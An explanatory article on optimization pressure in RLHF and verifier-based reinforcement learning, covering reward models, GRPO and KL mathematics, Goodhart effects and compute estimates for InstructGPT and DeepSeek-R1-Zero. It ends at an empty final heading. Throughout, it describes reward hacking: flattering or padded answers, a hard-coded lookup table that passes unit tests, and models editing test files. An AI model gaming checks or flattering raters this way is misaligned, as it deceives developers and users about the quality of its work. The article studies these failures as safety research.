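# Optimization pressure in RLHF and in reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards

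## How preference training and training on checkable answers work

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of existing text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably follow instructions or give correct answers. To improve this, developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and an update to the network makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, because it acts as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. The *grader* can be a person, another network or a short program, and the number it returns is the *reward*.

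From 2022 to 2024 the usual grader was a *reward model*, a network that developers train on human comparisons to predict which response people would prefer. Training with this grader is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Another grader, the *verifier*, became prominent with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. A verifier is a program that checks a response, for instance by running unit tests on code or comparing a number with the known answer. Training with a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models trained successfully this way.

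Both methods can start from the same prompt. One of Lambert's, for example, asks for a Python function, fib(n), that computes any term of the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ...), counting from n = 0. If the policy answers it sixteen times, some attempts will be correct, others will mishandle the base cases, and a few will surround the code with paragraphs of explanation. The grader scores each attempt, and the update raises the probability of the better ones and lowers that of the rest. One round of sampling, scoring and updating, over a batch of many prompts, is a *training step*. Nobody shows the policy a model answer during this stage, so training can only amplify what the policy already produces occasionally, whether good solutions or tricks.

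### Training on human preferences

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) set out what became the standard recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing demonstrations, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those demonstrations, using roughly 13,000 prompts. For the Fibonacci prompt, a contractor would write a working function, perhaps with a sentence of explanation. But about 57% of the requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which no program could have marked right or wrong.

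Next the contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a single prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. The team used these to train the reward model, a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The link between those numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical formula for paired contests:

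$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂. If the reward model gives a correct Fibonacci function 2.0 and a buggy one 0.5, the formula predicts that raters will choose the correct one 82% of the time. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the rater's actual choice. That loss is 0.20 if the rater picked the correct function and 1.70 if she picked the buggy one, and a larger loss moves the two scores further towards her choice. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

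Reward models predict human preferences imperfectly. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose comparisons were not in the training data about 70% of the time. Much of that error comes from disagreement among people, which tends to average out, but systematic error does not. If raters prefer longer answers, the reward model learns the same preference and applies it to every response the policy then writes.

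Reinforcement learning now begins and runs without human input. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the finished response, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general-purpose algorithm from 2017, computes the update. A raw score is hard to use alone, since 0.8 may be excellent on one prompt and poor on another. PPO therefore trains a second network, the *value function*, to estimate the expected reward, and uses the difference between actual and expected reward, the *advantage*. Tokens with a positive advantage become more probable. PPO also limits each update by removing the incentive to push the ratio between a token's new and old probability outside a narrow band, say 0.8 to 1.2. A token that had a 10% chance can rise to about 12% before that incentive disappears.

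That limit restrains speed. A long enough run of small steps can still end up anywhere, so developers also charge the policy for its distance from a *reference model*, usually the policy as it stood at the start of the run. The quantity to maximize becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, in units called nats, and the coefficient β sets the price of each nat. Suppose training has made one long-winded answer to the Fibonacci prompt 150 times as probable as it was under the reference model. The natural logarithm of 150 is about 5, so at β = 0.1 the response forfeits half a point of reward, which a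 higher score from the reward model has to make up.

Ouyang and colleagues added this KL penalty to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model. This makes sense because most of their comparisons involved text from models that had only imitated demonstrations, so the reward model's scores should be most reliable on similar text and least reliable on text unlike anything a rater had seen. For the final InstructGPT models, the team also added a term that rewarded ordinary text prediction, to recover performance lost on public benchmarks.

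### Training on checkable answers

In RLVR, a program does the scoring. For the Fibonacci prompt, the verifier runs the policy's code on inputs with known outputs. In Lambert's example, fib(0) must return 0, fib(1) must return 1, and fib(10) must return 55. The reward is 1 if all three tests pass and 0 otherwise, though some developers award partial credit for the share of tests passed. For math problems, the policy puts its final answer in a box, a line or two of code extracts it, and the reward depends on whether it equals the stored answer. The program checks only the final answer, so a correct one earns the reward even if the explanation is unclear or the reasoning is unsound.

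DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known open example. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a reward with two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer or passing code and one for enclosing the reasoning in designated tags. They trained an initial model, R1-Zero, by running reinforcement learning directly on the pretrained network, without demonstrations, because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would discover. For R1 itself, they brought back some demonstrations, and the last stage of reinforcement learning combined verifier rewards with reward-model scores for general requests. Such combinations are normal, and Lambert notes that reasoning models still go through large amounts of RLHF. This makes it hard to trace a released model's habits to one grader.

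The algorithm behind R1 was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. It keeps PPO's band on the probability ratio but drops the value function, a network typically about as large as the policy and costly to train. GRPO gets its baseline by comparing several responses to one prompt. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, response i receives the advantage

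$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and, where the reward comes only at the end, every token in the response shares it. Say four of the sixteen Fibonacci attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If only one attempt passes, its advantage is 3.87. If all sixteen pass, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Rare successes thus receive the strongest push, and the push is the same however the response came by its reward. Because everything depends on comparison within the group, as Lambert points out, developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than they use in RLHF.

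GRPO also has a KL penalty, but adds it directly to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Guo and colleagues replaced the reference model with the latest policy at regular intervals, so the penalty kept the policy close to a recent version but let it move further from its starting point over training.

PPO and GRPO can each be used with either reward models or checks for correct answers. Shao and colleagues first ran GRPO with reward models, and Lambert describes an earlier system, Tülu 3, whose developers used PPO with rewards for correct answers. A difference in behaviour between RLHF and RLVR is therefore not necessarily caused by a difference between PPO and GRPO.

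### Reward hacking and overoptimization

Reward models and verifiers both supply a *proxy reward*, the score that training maximizes in place of the quality developers want. *Reward hacking* means raising that score in ways the developers did not intend, without achieving the quality it stands for.

Policies trained with a reward model typically hack it through the way they write. An answer to the Fibonacci prompt might surround a mediocre function with a compliment on the question, a short history of the sequence and a reassuring summary. If raters leaned towards answers that looked thorough, the reward model will overrate this one and training will produce more like it. Lambert records that early RLHF systems did drift towards longer responses for marginal gains in preference rankings. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe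 other cases, including models that matched their answers to a supervisor's stated views regardless of truth, and policies whose text scored very highly with the reward model but badly with human raters. In the second case, the reward model mispredicted what raters would prefer, which better data might fix. Flattery is harder to fix because raters may actually prefer it, and then even a perfect predictor of their choices would reward it. Direct human supervision has the same weakness. In an early robotics experiment that Ngo and colleagues recount, a policy that was supposed to grab a ball learned to place its claw between the ball and the camera, and its supervisors rewarded it because it appeared to have grasped the ball.

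A verifier invites a different trick. This function passes all three of Lambert's tests:

```python
def fib(n):
    return {0: 0, 1: 1, 10: 55}[n]
```

The function is a lookup table of the expected outputs, and it crashes when called with fib(7). It still earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct solution, and would receive the same advantage in a GRPO group. A person reading the code would reject it in seconds but might well be fooled by the padded answer, even though padding earns no extra reward from a unit test. More tests would catch this table, but they help less if the policy can access the test files or find the expected outputs elsewhere in its environment.

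Formal definitions differ on where hacking starts. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order. In their example, a householder values three clean rooms equally but rewards a robot only for the attic. Cleaning the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as occurring when the trained policy's true reward falls below that of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. By that definition, a coding model that hard-codes its answer to one problem in fifty but gets much better at the other forty-nine is not reward hacking, because it has improved overall.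 Its user would probably disagree, and complaints about reasoning models concern individual acts of this sort, so the broader sense of the term suits them better.

*Overoptimization* is the stage of training in which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) demonstrated it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using one large reward model in place of human judgment and training policies against smaller models that imitated it. The policy's score from the large model rose at first and later fell, while its score from the smaller model kept rising. Hacks can appear well before quality starts to fall if real improvement elsewhere outweighs them. A policy could even hack a few problems throughout a run without ever reaching overoptimization.

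### Grader or pressure

Some of the best-known forecasts of 2022 expected problems to come from human feedback. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra predicted that models trained largely on human feedback would "play the training game", making their behaviour look as good as possible to evaluators whatever the evaluators intended. Ngo and colleagues likewise expected RLHF to reward the exploitation of human fallibility. Neither forecast called automated rewards safe, and Cotra focused on human feedback because researchers disagreed about its risks, while many already thought automated rewards were risky. Even so, most of the conspicuous cases of 2025 involved reasoning models that gamed unit tests and other automated checks, in domains where Lambert describes models as robust to over-optimization. The type of grader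 could explain this, since flaws in a program may be easier to find than flaws in human judgment, or may yield reward more reliably. Another possible explanation is *optimization pressure*, meaning how hard training pushes the policy towards high proxy reward. Developers ran RLVR for much longer than RLHF, often with a weaker KL penalty, and Guo and colleagues used preference rewards only at the end of their final run after finding that more steps on them could lead to reward hacking. Because the grader and the pressure changed together, the record of released models isn't enough to separate their effects. At equal pressure, verifiers should produce more hacking than reward models if the grader is responsible, and about the same amount if pressure is.

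## What theory says about measuring pressure and when it leads to hacking

Comparing reward models with verifiers at equal pressure requires a way to measure pressure. Researchers can use four measures: the KL divergence between the trained policy and the model it started from, the number of training steps or sampled responses, the compute spent, and the rise in proxy reward. Of two runs, the one under much more pressure by one measure can be under much less by another.

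### Four measures of pressure

Theoretical work mostly uses KL divergence, partly because one simple method of optimization, *best-of-n sampling*, has a KL that anyone can calculate. A developer draws n responses from the reference model, scores them and keeps the best, without training anything. Suppose no two responses have the same score, and let u be the share of the reference model's responses that score lower than a given one. For a single random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws it has the density nuⁿ⁻¹, and so

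$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

That gives a KL of 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Increasing the number of samples sixtyfold, from 1,000 to 60,000, raises the KL by only about 70%.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that this widely used formula is an upper bound on the KL. It is accurate when the n draws rarely include the same response twice. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs with rewards of 0 and 1. The formula grows without limit as n increases, but the true KL never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, which is the KL of a policy that always gives the better output. A pass/fail verifier has a similar effect, since it sorts all responses into two classes. If a quarter of the reference model's Fibonacci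 attempts pass, a policy that always passes can have a KL as low as ln 4, about 1.4 nats. The KL can therefore be small even when training against a verifier has no reward left to gain.

KL also depends on the optimization method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. Best-of-n searches close to the reference model, whereas each training step starts from the previous step's policy. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They warned against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between methods. A policy can change in ways that don't affect its score but still increase KL, such as using different synonyms.

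KL can also understate how much a model has changed, and this error matters more for reward hacking than overstating the change. If training raises the frequency of an exploit from one in a million responses to one in a hundred, without otherwise changing the relative probabilities of responses, the exploit becomes 10,000 times as common. Yet the KL from the reference model is only 0.08 nats, less than half that of picking the better of two samples. Response length also distorts KL, because the KL of a whole response is the sum of the KLs at its tokens. An average drift of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.1 nats over a short answer of 100 tokens and 10 nats over 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

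Steps and responses are easier to count. But a step can involve a few dozen responses or several thousand, and its effect on the policy depends on the learning rate and on how many prompts still produce a mix of high and low rewards. The number of responses at least measures how many chances the policy had to produce something new. Compute also depends on the size of the model and the length of its answers, neither of which necessarily increases optimization pressure. When Gao and colleagues replaced a policy of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, each token took roughly five times as much compute to produce, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same.

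The rise in proxy reward is the most direct measure of pressure, since training maximizes it. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when they plotted true quality against proxy reward instead of KL. But the units do not carry over from one grader to another. A reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero and scale, while a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. Developers can avoid this problem by measuring how often the optimized policy's response outscores the reference model's. However, Beirami and colleagues showed that this win rate is at most n/(n+1) for best-of-n sampling, or 94% for n = 16 and 99.9% for n = 1,000, so it barely changes once the pressure is high. A rise in proxy reward also looks the same whether the policy has learned to solve problems or to cheat.

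A fair comparison of two graders therefore has to hold the model, prompts and algorithm fixed and report more than one of these measures. For comparing released models, the number of sampled responses is probably the most useful measure, because it affects whether the policy came across an exploit.

### What a KL penalty allows

The penalized objective from RLHF, average reward minus β times the KL from the reference model, has an exact solution. Call its value J(π) for a single prompt, and define a candidate policy

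$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

an identity that *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) includes in a slightly more general form. The first term does not depend on π, and the KL is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique best policy. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) adds the one condition, that Z must be finite.

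With a KL penalty of coefficient β, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's ratio between the probabilities of two responses by e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. With β = 0.02 and a reward gap of 1, that factor is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. A penalty this small would not prevent an exploit that began at a probability of one in a million. Switching to it completely adds ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats of KL divergence, for a penalty of 0.02 × 13.8 = 0.28, while the reward rises by 1. The penalty would keep the exploit's probability below one half only if it began below about one in 5 × 10²¹, and a policy would never sample such a rare response anyway. At this coefficient, the policy stays near the reference model mainly because the developer stops the run. Similarly, in experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty affected true quality much as stopping earlier would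 have, although they suspected that the result was sensitive to other settings. The penalty would matter more with a larger β or smaller differences in reward.

GRPO changes the formula. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where the algorithm settles if it runs until the policy stops changing, leaving aside the limit on each update. They found two differences from the RLHF solution. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, turns β into an effective βσ, which shrinks as the policy concentrates on responses with the same reward. Its penalty also behaves like KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence taken in the other direction, which can be a very different quantity. For best-of-1,000 sampling, the bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) come to 5.9 nats one way and 992 the other.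 With large groups, GRPO's resting point satisfies

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{1 - \dfrac{r(y) - \bar r}{\beta\sigma}}$$

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under π itself. For a question with two possible answers, Vojnovic and Yun showed that the better one ends up with a probability of at least 1/(1+β²). At β = 0.04, the default at the time in TRL, a training library from the company Hugging Face, this is 99.8%. It holds however rare the answer was at the start, provided its probability was above zero, and however small its lead in reward. Under the exponential formula with the same β and a reward gap of 1, an answer that began at one in 10¹⁵ would still be rare at the end.

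Both formulas multiply a response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so training against a pass/fail verifier raises the probability of every passing response to a prompt in the same proportion. Suppose honest solutions pass a quarter of the time and an exploit appears once in a million attempts. The exploit makes up about four in a million of the passing responses, both before and after training. But if the model solves the problem honestly only once in ten million attempts, the exploit accounts for 91% of the passes, and a policy that learns to pass will do so mostly by using the exploit. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with 0/1 rewards raises the success rate above the reference model's, but it counts any response with a reward of 1 as a success, including exploits.

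Verifier hacking should therefore start mainly on problems the policy cannot solve. A reward model's scores, by contrast, vary continuously, so as β falls, the best policy for a given prompt keeps moving towards the single highest-scoring response, even if decent answers were already common. Because one network answers every prompt, a habit learned on problems it cannot solve could spread to ones it can, which neither formula accounts for.

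### Pressure as search

Both solutions describe where training would end up, and a real run can get there only through responses that it samples. If an exploit has probability q per response, the chance that it appears at least once in N responses is

$$1 - (1-q)^N \approx 1 - e^{-qN}$$

The table applies this to 256,000 responses, about as many as Ouyang and colleagues sampled for InstructGPT, and to 5.3 million, about as many as DeepSeek sampled for R1-Zero.

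| Probability of the exploit per response | Chance in 256,000 responses | Chance in 5.3 million responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 23% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.3% | 5% |

Run length makes the most difference in the middle row. Both runs would find the common exploit and probably miss the rarest one. Even in the middle row, the policy might find an exploit without adopting it. GRPO weights rare successes most heavily, but each update is small, and the exploit might not turn up again for hundreds of thousands of responses. It would appear about five times on average in the longer run.

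The calculation treats q as fixed, but q depends on both the model and the grader. A weak model may lack any knowledge of how a test suite works, while a stronger one may try to edit the test files once in every thousand hard problems. If the developer blocks access to those files, that exploit disappears. Reward models often favor flaws that ordinary responses already contain to some degree, such as padding or flattery. The policy needs little search to find these flaws, so even a short run can amplify them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes optimization as search pressure that drives policies into a grader's blind spots, and applies this to both reward models and verifiers. In its account, a verifier's blind spot is everything about a response except the result the verifier checks.

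Only the product qN matters here, so making a run twenty times as long has the same effect as making the grader's exploits twenty times as easy to find.

### When the proxy and true quality separate

A high score does harm only if it stops indicating quality. Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, holds that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. In its mildest form, *regressional Goodhart*, the proxy is the true reward X plus independent noise Z. When both are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the expected true reward of a response with proxy score s is

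$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise in the proxy score has the same variance as quality, a response that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and half of the apparent improvement is due to noise. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, the same response has an expected quality of 3.2. Quality always rises less than the score does, but more pressure never makes the policy worse. Gao and colleagues pointed out that this effect therefore cannot explain the fall in quality they observed. They attributed the fall mostly to *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimization leads the policy to produce responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the usual link between score and quality weakens.

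*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares best-of-n sampling to an auction in which the highest bidder is most likely to have overestimated the prize. It proves that, under certain conditions, true quality follows one of four patterns as n increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall, which the paper calls reward hacking. In that last case, a single n is best, and a developer with some measurements of true quality can look for it. The analysis assumes that every response has a distinct score. With a pass/fail verifier and a fixed prompt, quality has no turning point, because its average moves steadily towards the average among passing responses.

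How quickly large reward errors become rare can matter more than the errors' variance. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if very high values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if reward errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, while being no better than that model. Their construction takes all the responses that score above a very high threshold t and raises their combined probability to c/t, for any chosen constant c. Because each of these responses scores at least t, the average reward rises by about c or more, while the KL shrinks towards zero as t increases.

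Suppose, for example, that the probability of a score above x falls as 1/x³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses gains at least one point of average reward with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. It answers normally the other 999 times, so its true quality barely changes. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same shift would require a KL divergence of about 500 nats. The derivation of π\* also fails when rewards are heavy-tailed, because Z is infinite for every value of β.

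Kwa and colleagues also proved that when quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the true quality of the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weight β shrinks. They tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly normally distributed, although one set of random inputs gave ambiguous results. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences and found none that would raise reward much while keeping the policy close to the reference model. A policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the reference model and gain less than 0.03 of reward.

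Independence is the less plausible assumption. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, a grader scores very good and very bad responses exactly but makes large, unbiased errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre responses, so quality stays within one standard deviation of average however hard the developer selects. They think similar dependence between error and quality explains why overoptimization occurs even though reward models appear light-tailed. They also note that their theorem shows only that bad low-KL policies exist, and training may well not find them. A bounded reward rules out the failure the theorem describes. If a verifier returns 0 or 1, using an exploit in 1% of responses raises the average reward by at most 0.01, so the policy has to hack often to gain much.

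### How much pressure the preference data can support

Even a reward model with well-behaved errors knows only so much about what people want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on the improvement that any policy can get from M comparisons and a budget of K nats of KL:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here Δ is the average gain in true reward over the reference model, and σ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses. The number p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and it represents how much comparisons collected on one prompt help with another.

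The bound combines two limits. The first is that a policy that moves K nats from the reference model can gain at most σ√(2K), even when it is optimized against the true reward of every response. Best-of-1,000 sampling against the true reward comes close, with a gain of 3.2σ where the limit is 3.4σ. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and they give no information about the rewards of other responses. The best of m independent normal draws averages at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean, so the gain can grow no faster than the square root of the logarithm of M.

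Extra data therefore raises the cap surprisingly little. Going from 33,000 comparisons to 3.3 million raises ln M from 10.4 to 15.0 and the cap by about 20%. With p as low as 0.01, the cap rises by 31%, though from a lower base. The same hundredfold increase in data justifies only about 4.6 (ln 100) more nats of KL. Beyond that point, more optimization cannot raise the cap, and Aouad and colleagues warn that it risks overoptimizing the proxy, although the bound does not predict a decline.

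They checked the formula using a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of human judges, and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(ln M) fitted the highest true reward from best-of-n sampling with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. A curve in ln M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the results support steeply diminishing returns more strongly than they support the exact formula. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

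The proof assumes that true rewards are independent and normally distributed, that the reference model's choices are unrelated to them, and that the developer fixes the pairs in advance. Independence means that a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair. Real reward models generalize, for instance by learning that raters prefer code that runs, so the exact cap may not apply to them. Because the pairs are fixed in advance, the proof also doesn't cover collecting fresh comparisons on the policy's latest responses, a common remedy for overoptimization.

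The cap imposed by preference data probably does not apply to a verifier, though this is an inference, because Aouad and colleagues derived their bound only for comparisons. A reward model can score any number of new responses, but what it learned about human preferences still comes from the same M comparisons. A verifier runs each new response against the tests or the stored answer, so every sample provides new evidence about whether that response passes, and a longer run can keep producing real improvement as the KL grows. The verifier's errors remain, however. The three Fibonacci tests would give a lookup table full marks at any point in the run, and a longer run gives the policy more chances to write one.

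## How long and how large the published training runs were

Few developers publish the settings of their reinforcement learning runs, and those who do use different units. A "step" can mean a round of sampling or an update to the network, and some developers report compute in GPU-hours while others report it in arithmetic operations. In common units, the best-documented RLVR runs used many more responses than the best-documented RLHF runs, slightly more rounds of sampling, and possibly no more compute relative to pretraining, at least until early 2025.

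### InstructGPT and Llama 2

Ouyang and colleagues, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, sampled 256,000 responses to about 31,000 prompts, roughly eight per prompt, with a limit of about 1,000 tokens per response. They sampled 512 responses at each of 500 training steps, split each batch into eight parts, and updated the network once on each part, for a total of 4,000 updates.

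The run for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, took 60 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.) That is 1.6% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days it took to pretrain GPT-3.

Most of that 1.6% probably went on the ordinary text prediction that the team mixed in, which used eight passages of pretraining text for every response, about 2 million in all. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token. If each passage filled the model's 2,000-token context, the passages alone took

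$$2.05\times10^{6} \times 2{,}000 \times 6 \times 175\times10^{9} \approx 4.3\times10^{21}$$

operations, or 50 of the 60 petaflop/s-days. Reinforcement learning proper would then have used about 10, or 0.3% of pretraining. The passage length is an assumption, and shorter passages would leave a larger remainder.

The training runs for Meta's Llama 2 chat models were of similar length. Touvron and colleagues (2023) ran PPO for 200 to 400 rounds of 512 responses each, or about 102,000 to 205,000 responses in total, and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

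### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, for a total of 5.3 million responses, about 21 times as many as for InstructGPT. Each step was a single update to the network. They sampled 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, one per update, so the run had 650 rounds of sampling. That is 30% more rounds than InstructGPT's 500, and the run had 2.6 times as many updates. Comparing InstructGPT's "500 steps" with R1-Zero's "10,400 steps" therefore mixes rounds of sampling with updates, and exaggerates the difference in both.

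R1-Zero and InstructGPT differ most in how many tokens their policies generated during training. R1-Zero's responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and up to 65,536 after step 8,200. If they averaged 4,000 tokens, which is probably low for the end of the run, the policy generated 21 billion tokens in total. InstructGPT's policy generated at most 256 million.

Sampling more responses makes the policy more likely to produce rare exploits. Every response in a round comes from the same version of the policy, so the number of rounds determines how often training can build on earlier exploits. R1-Zero's run had far more chances to produce a rare exploit, without many more chances to refine it.

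Much of the extra sampling also went to new prompts. R1-Zero made 1.6 passes through its questions, with 16 responses per question each time. That is about 26 attempts per question, roughly three times InstructGPT's eight. The ratio may be higher, because Guo and colleagues list only about 80,000 checkable prompts in their supplement. If R1-Zero used no others, it answered each one about 67 times.

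For the first reinforcement learning stage of R1 itself, Guo and colleagues also loosened the limit on each update. They set the width of the band on the probability ratio to 10, compared with 0.2 for Ouyang and colleagues. Within one round, a token can then become eleven times as probable, rather than 1.2 times, before the incentive to push it further disappears. Guo and colleagues found that narrow bands cut off learning from many tokens, although very wide ones could make training unstable.

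R1's last stage took 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the final 400. If the batch size was still 512, those 400 steps produced about 205,000 responses, including some answers to reasoning problems, which verifiers scored. So R1's RLHF was no longer than InstructGPT's, partly because DeepSeek feared reward hacking in a longer run, and the large increase in training was on checkable answers.

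### R1-Zero's share of pretraining compute

One widely used estimate of the computation used to train R1-Zero is far too high. It comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing in AI. *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, published soon after the model's release in January 2025, estimated that the run took about 6 × 10²³ operations, a fifth of the 3 × 10²⁴ used to pretrain the base model, DeepSeek-V3.

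DeepSeek had not yet disclosed its batch size, so Epoch borrowed one from the company's earlier work: 1,024 questions per step and 64 responses to each. It assumed 8,000 steps and 4,000 tokens per response. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, and Epoch allowed 8 operations per parameter per token for writing the response and learning from it. Hence

$$8{,}000 \times 1{,}024 \times 64 \times 4{,}000 \times 37\times10^{9} \times 8 \approx 6\times10^{23}$$

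Epoch assumed a batch size of 65,536 responses per step and called this its biggest source of uncertainty. The actual run used 512. With 5.3 million responses in total, the same formula gives 6 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.2% of pretraining compute. Longer responses late in the run would raise this somewhat.

The hardware record leads to a similar correction. Guo and colleagues used 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Even if every GPU had run constantly at the peak speed Epoch assumed, 1.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, together they would have completed only 5.5 × 10²³ operations, and real runs fall far short of peak speed.

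Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that reinforcement learning achieves 5 to 20% of the H800's 16-bit peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. R1-Zero would then have used 1.8 × 10²² to 7.2 × 10²² operations, or 0.6 to 2.4% of pretraining. Their appendix has a lower utilization range, 1 to 10%, which gives 0.1 to 1.2% of pretraining and fits better with the count from responses.

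V3's pretraining took about 2.66 million H800-hours by Epoch's calculation, so R1-Zero added 3.8% in GPU time. All the work on R1-Zero and R1 together, including 5,000 GPU-hours to create fine-tuning data, took 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.5% of the pretraining time. The share is higher in GPU-hours than in operations because much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating responses, which uses the chips less efficiently than pretraining does.

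Reinforcement learning therefore took perhaps 7 to 80 times as many operations for R1-Zero as for InstructGPT, but pretraining R1-Zero's base model also took many more operations than pretraining GPT-3. The increase in reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining could be anywhere from nothing to about ninefold. It's hard to be more precise without knowing how efficiently DeepSeek's GPUs ran or how long InstructGPT's passages were.

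### Larger runs and a much smaller one

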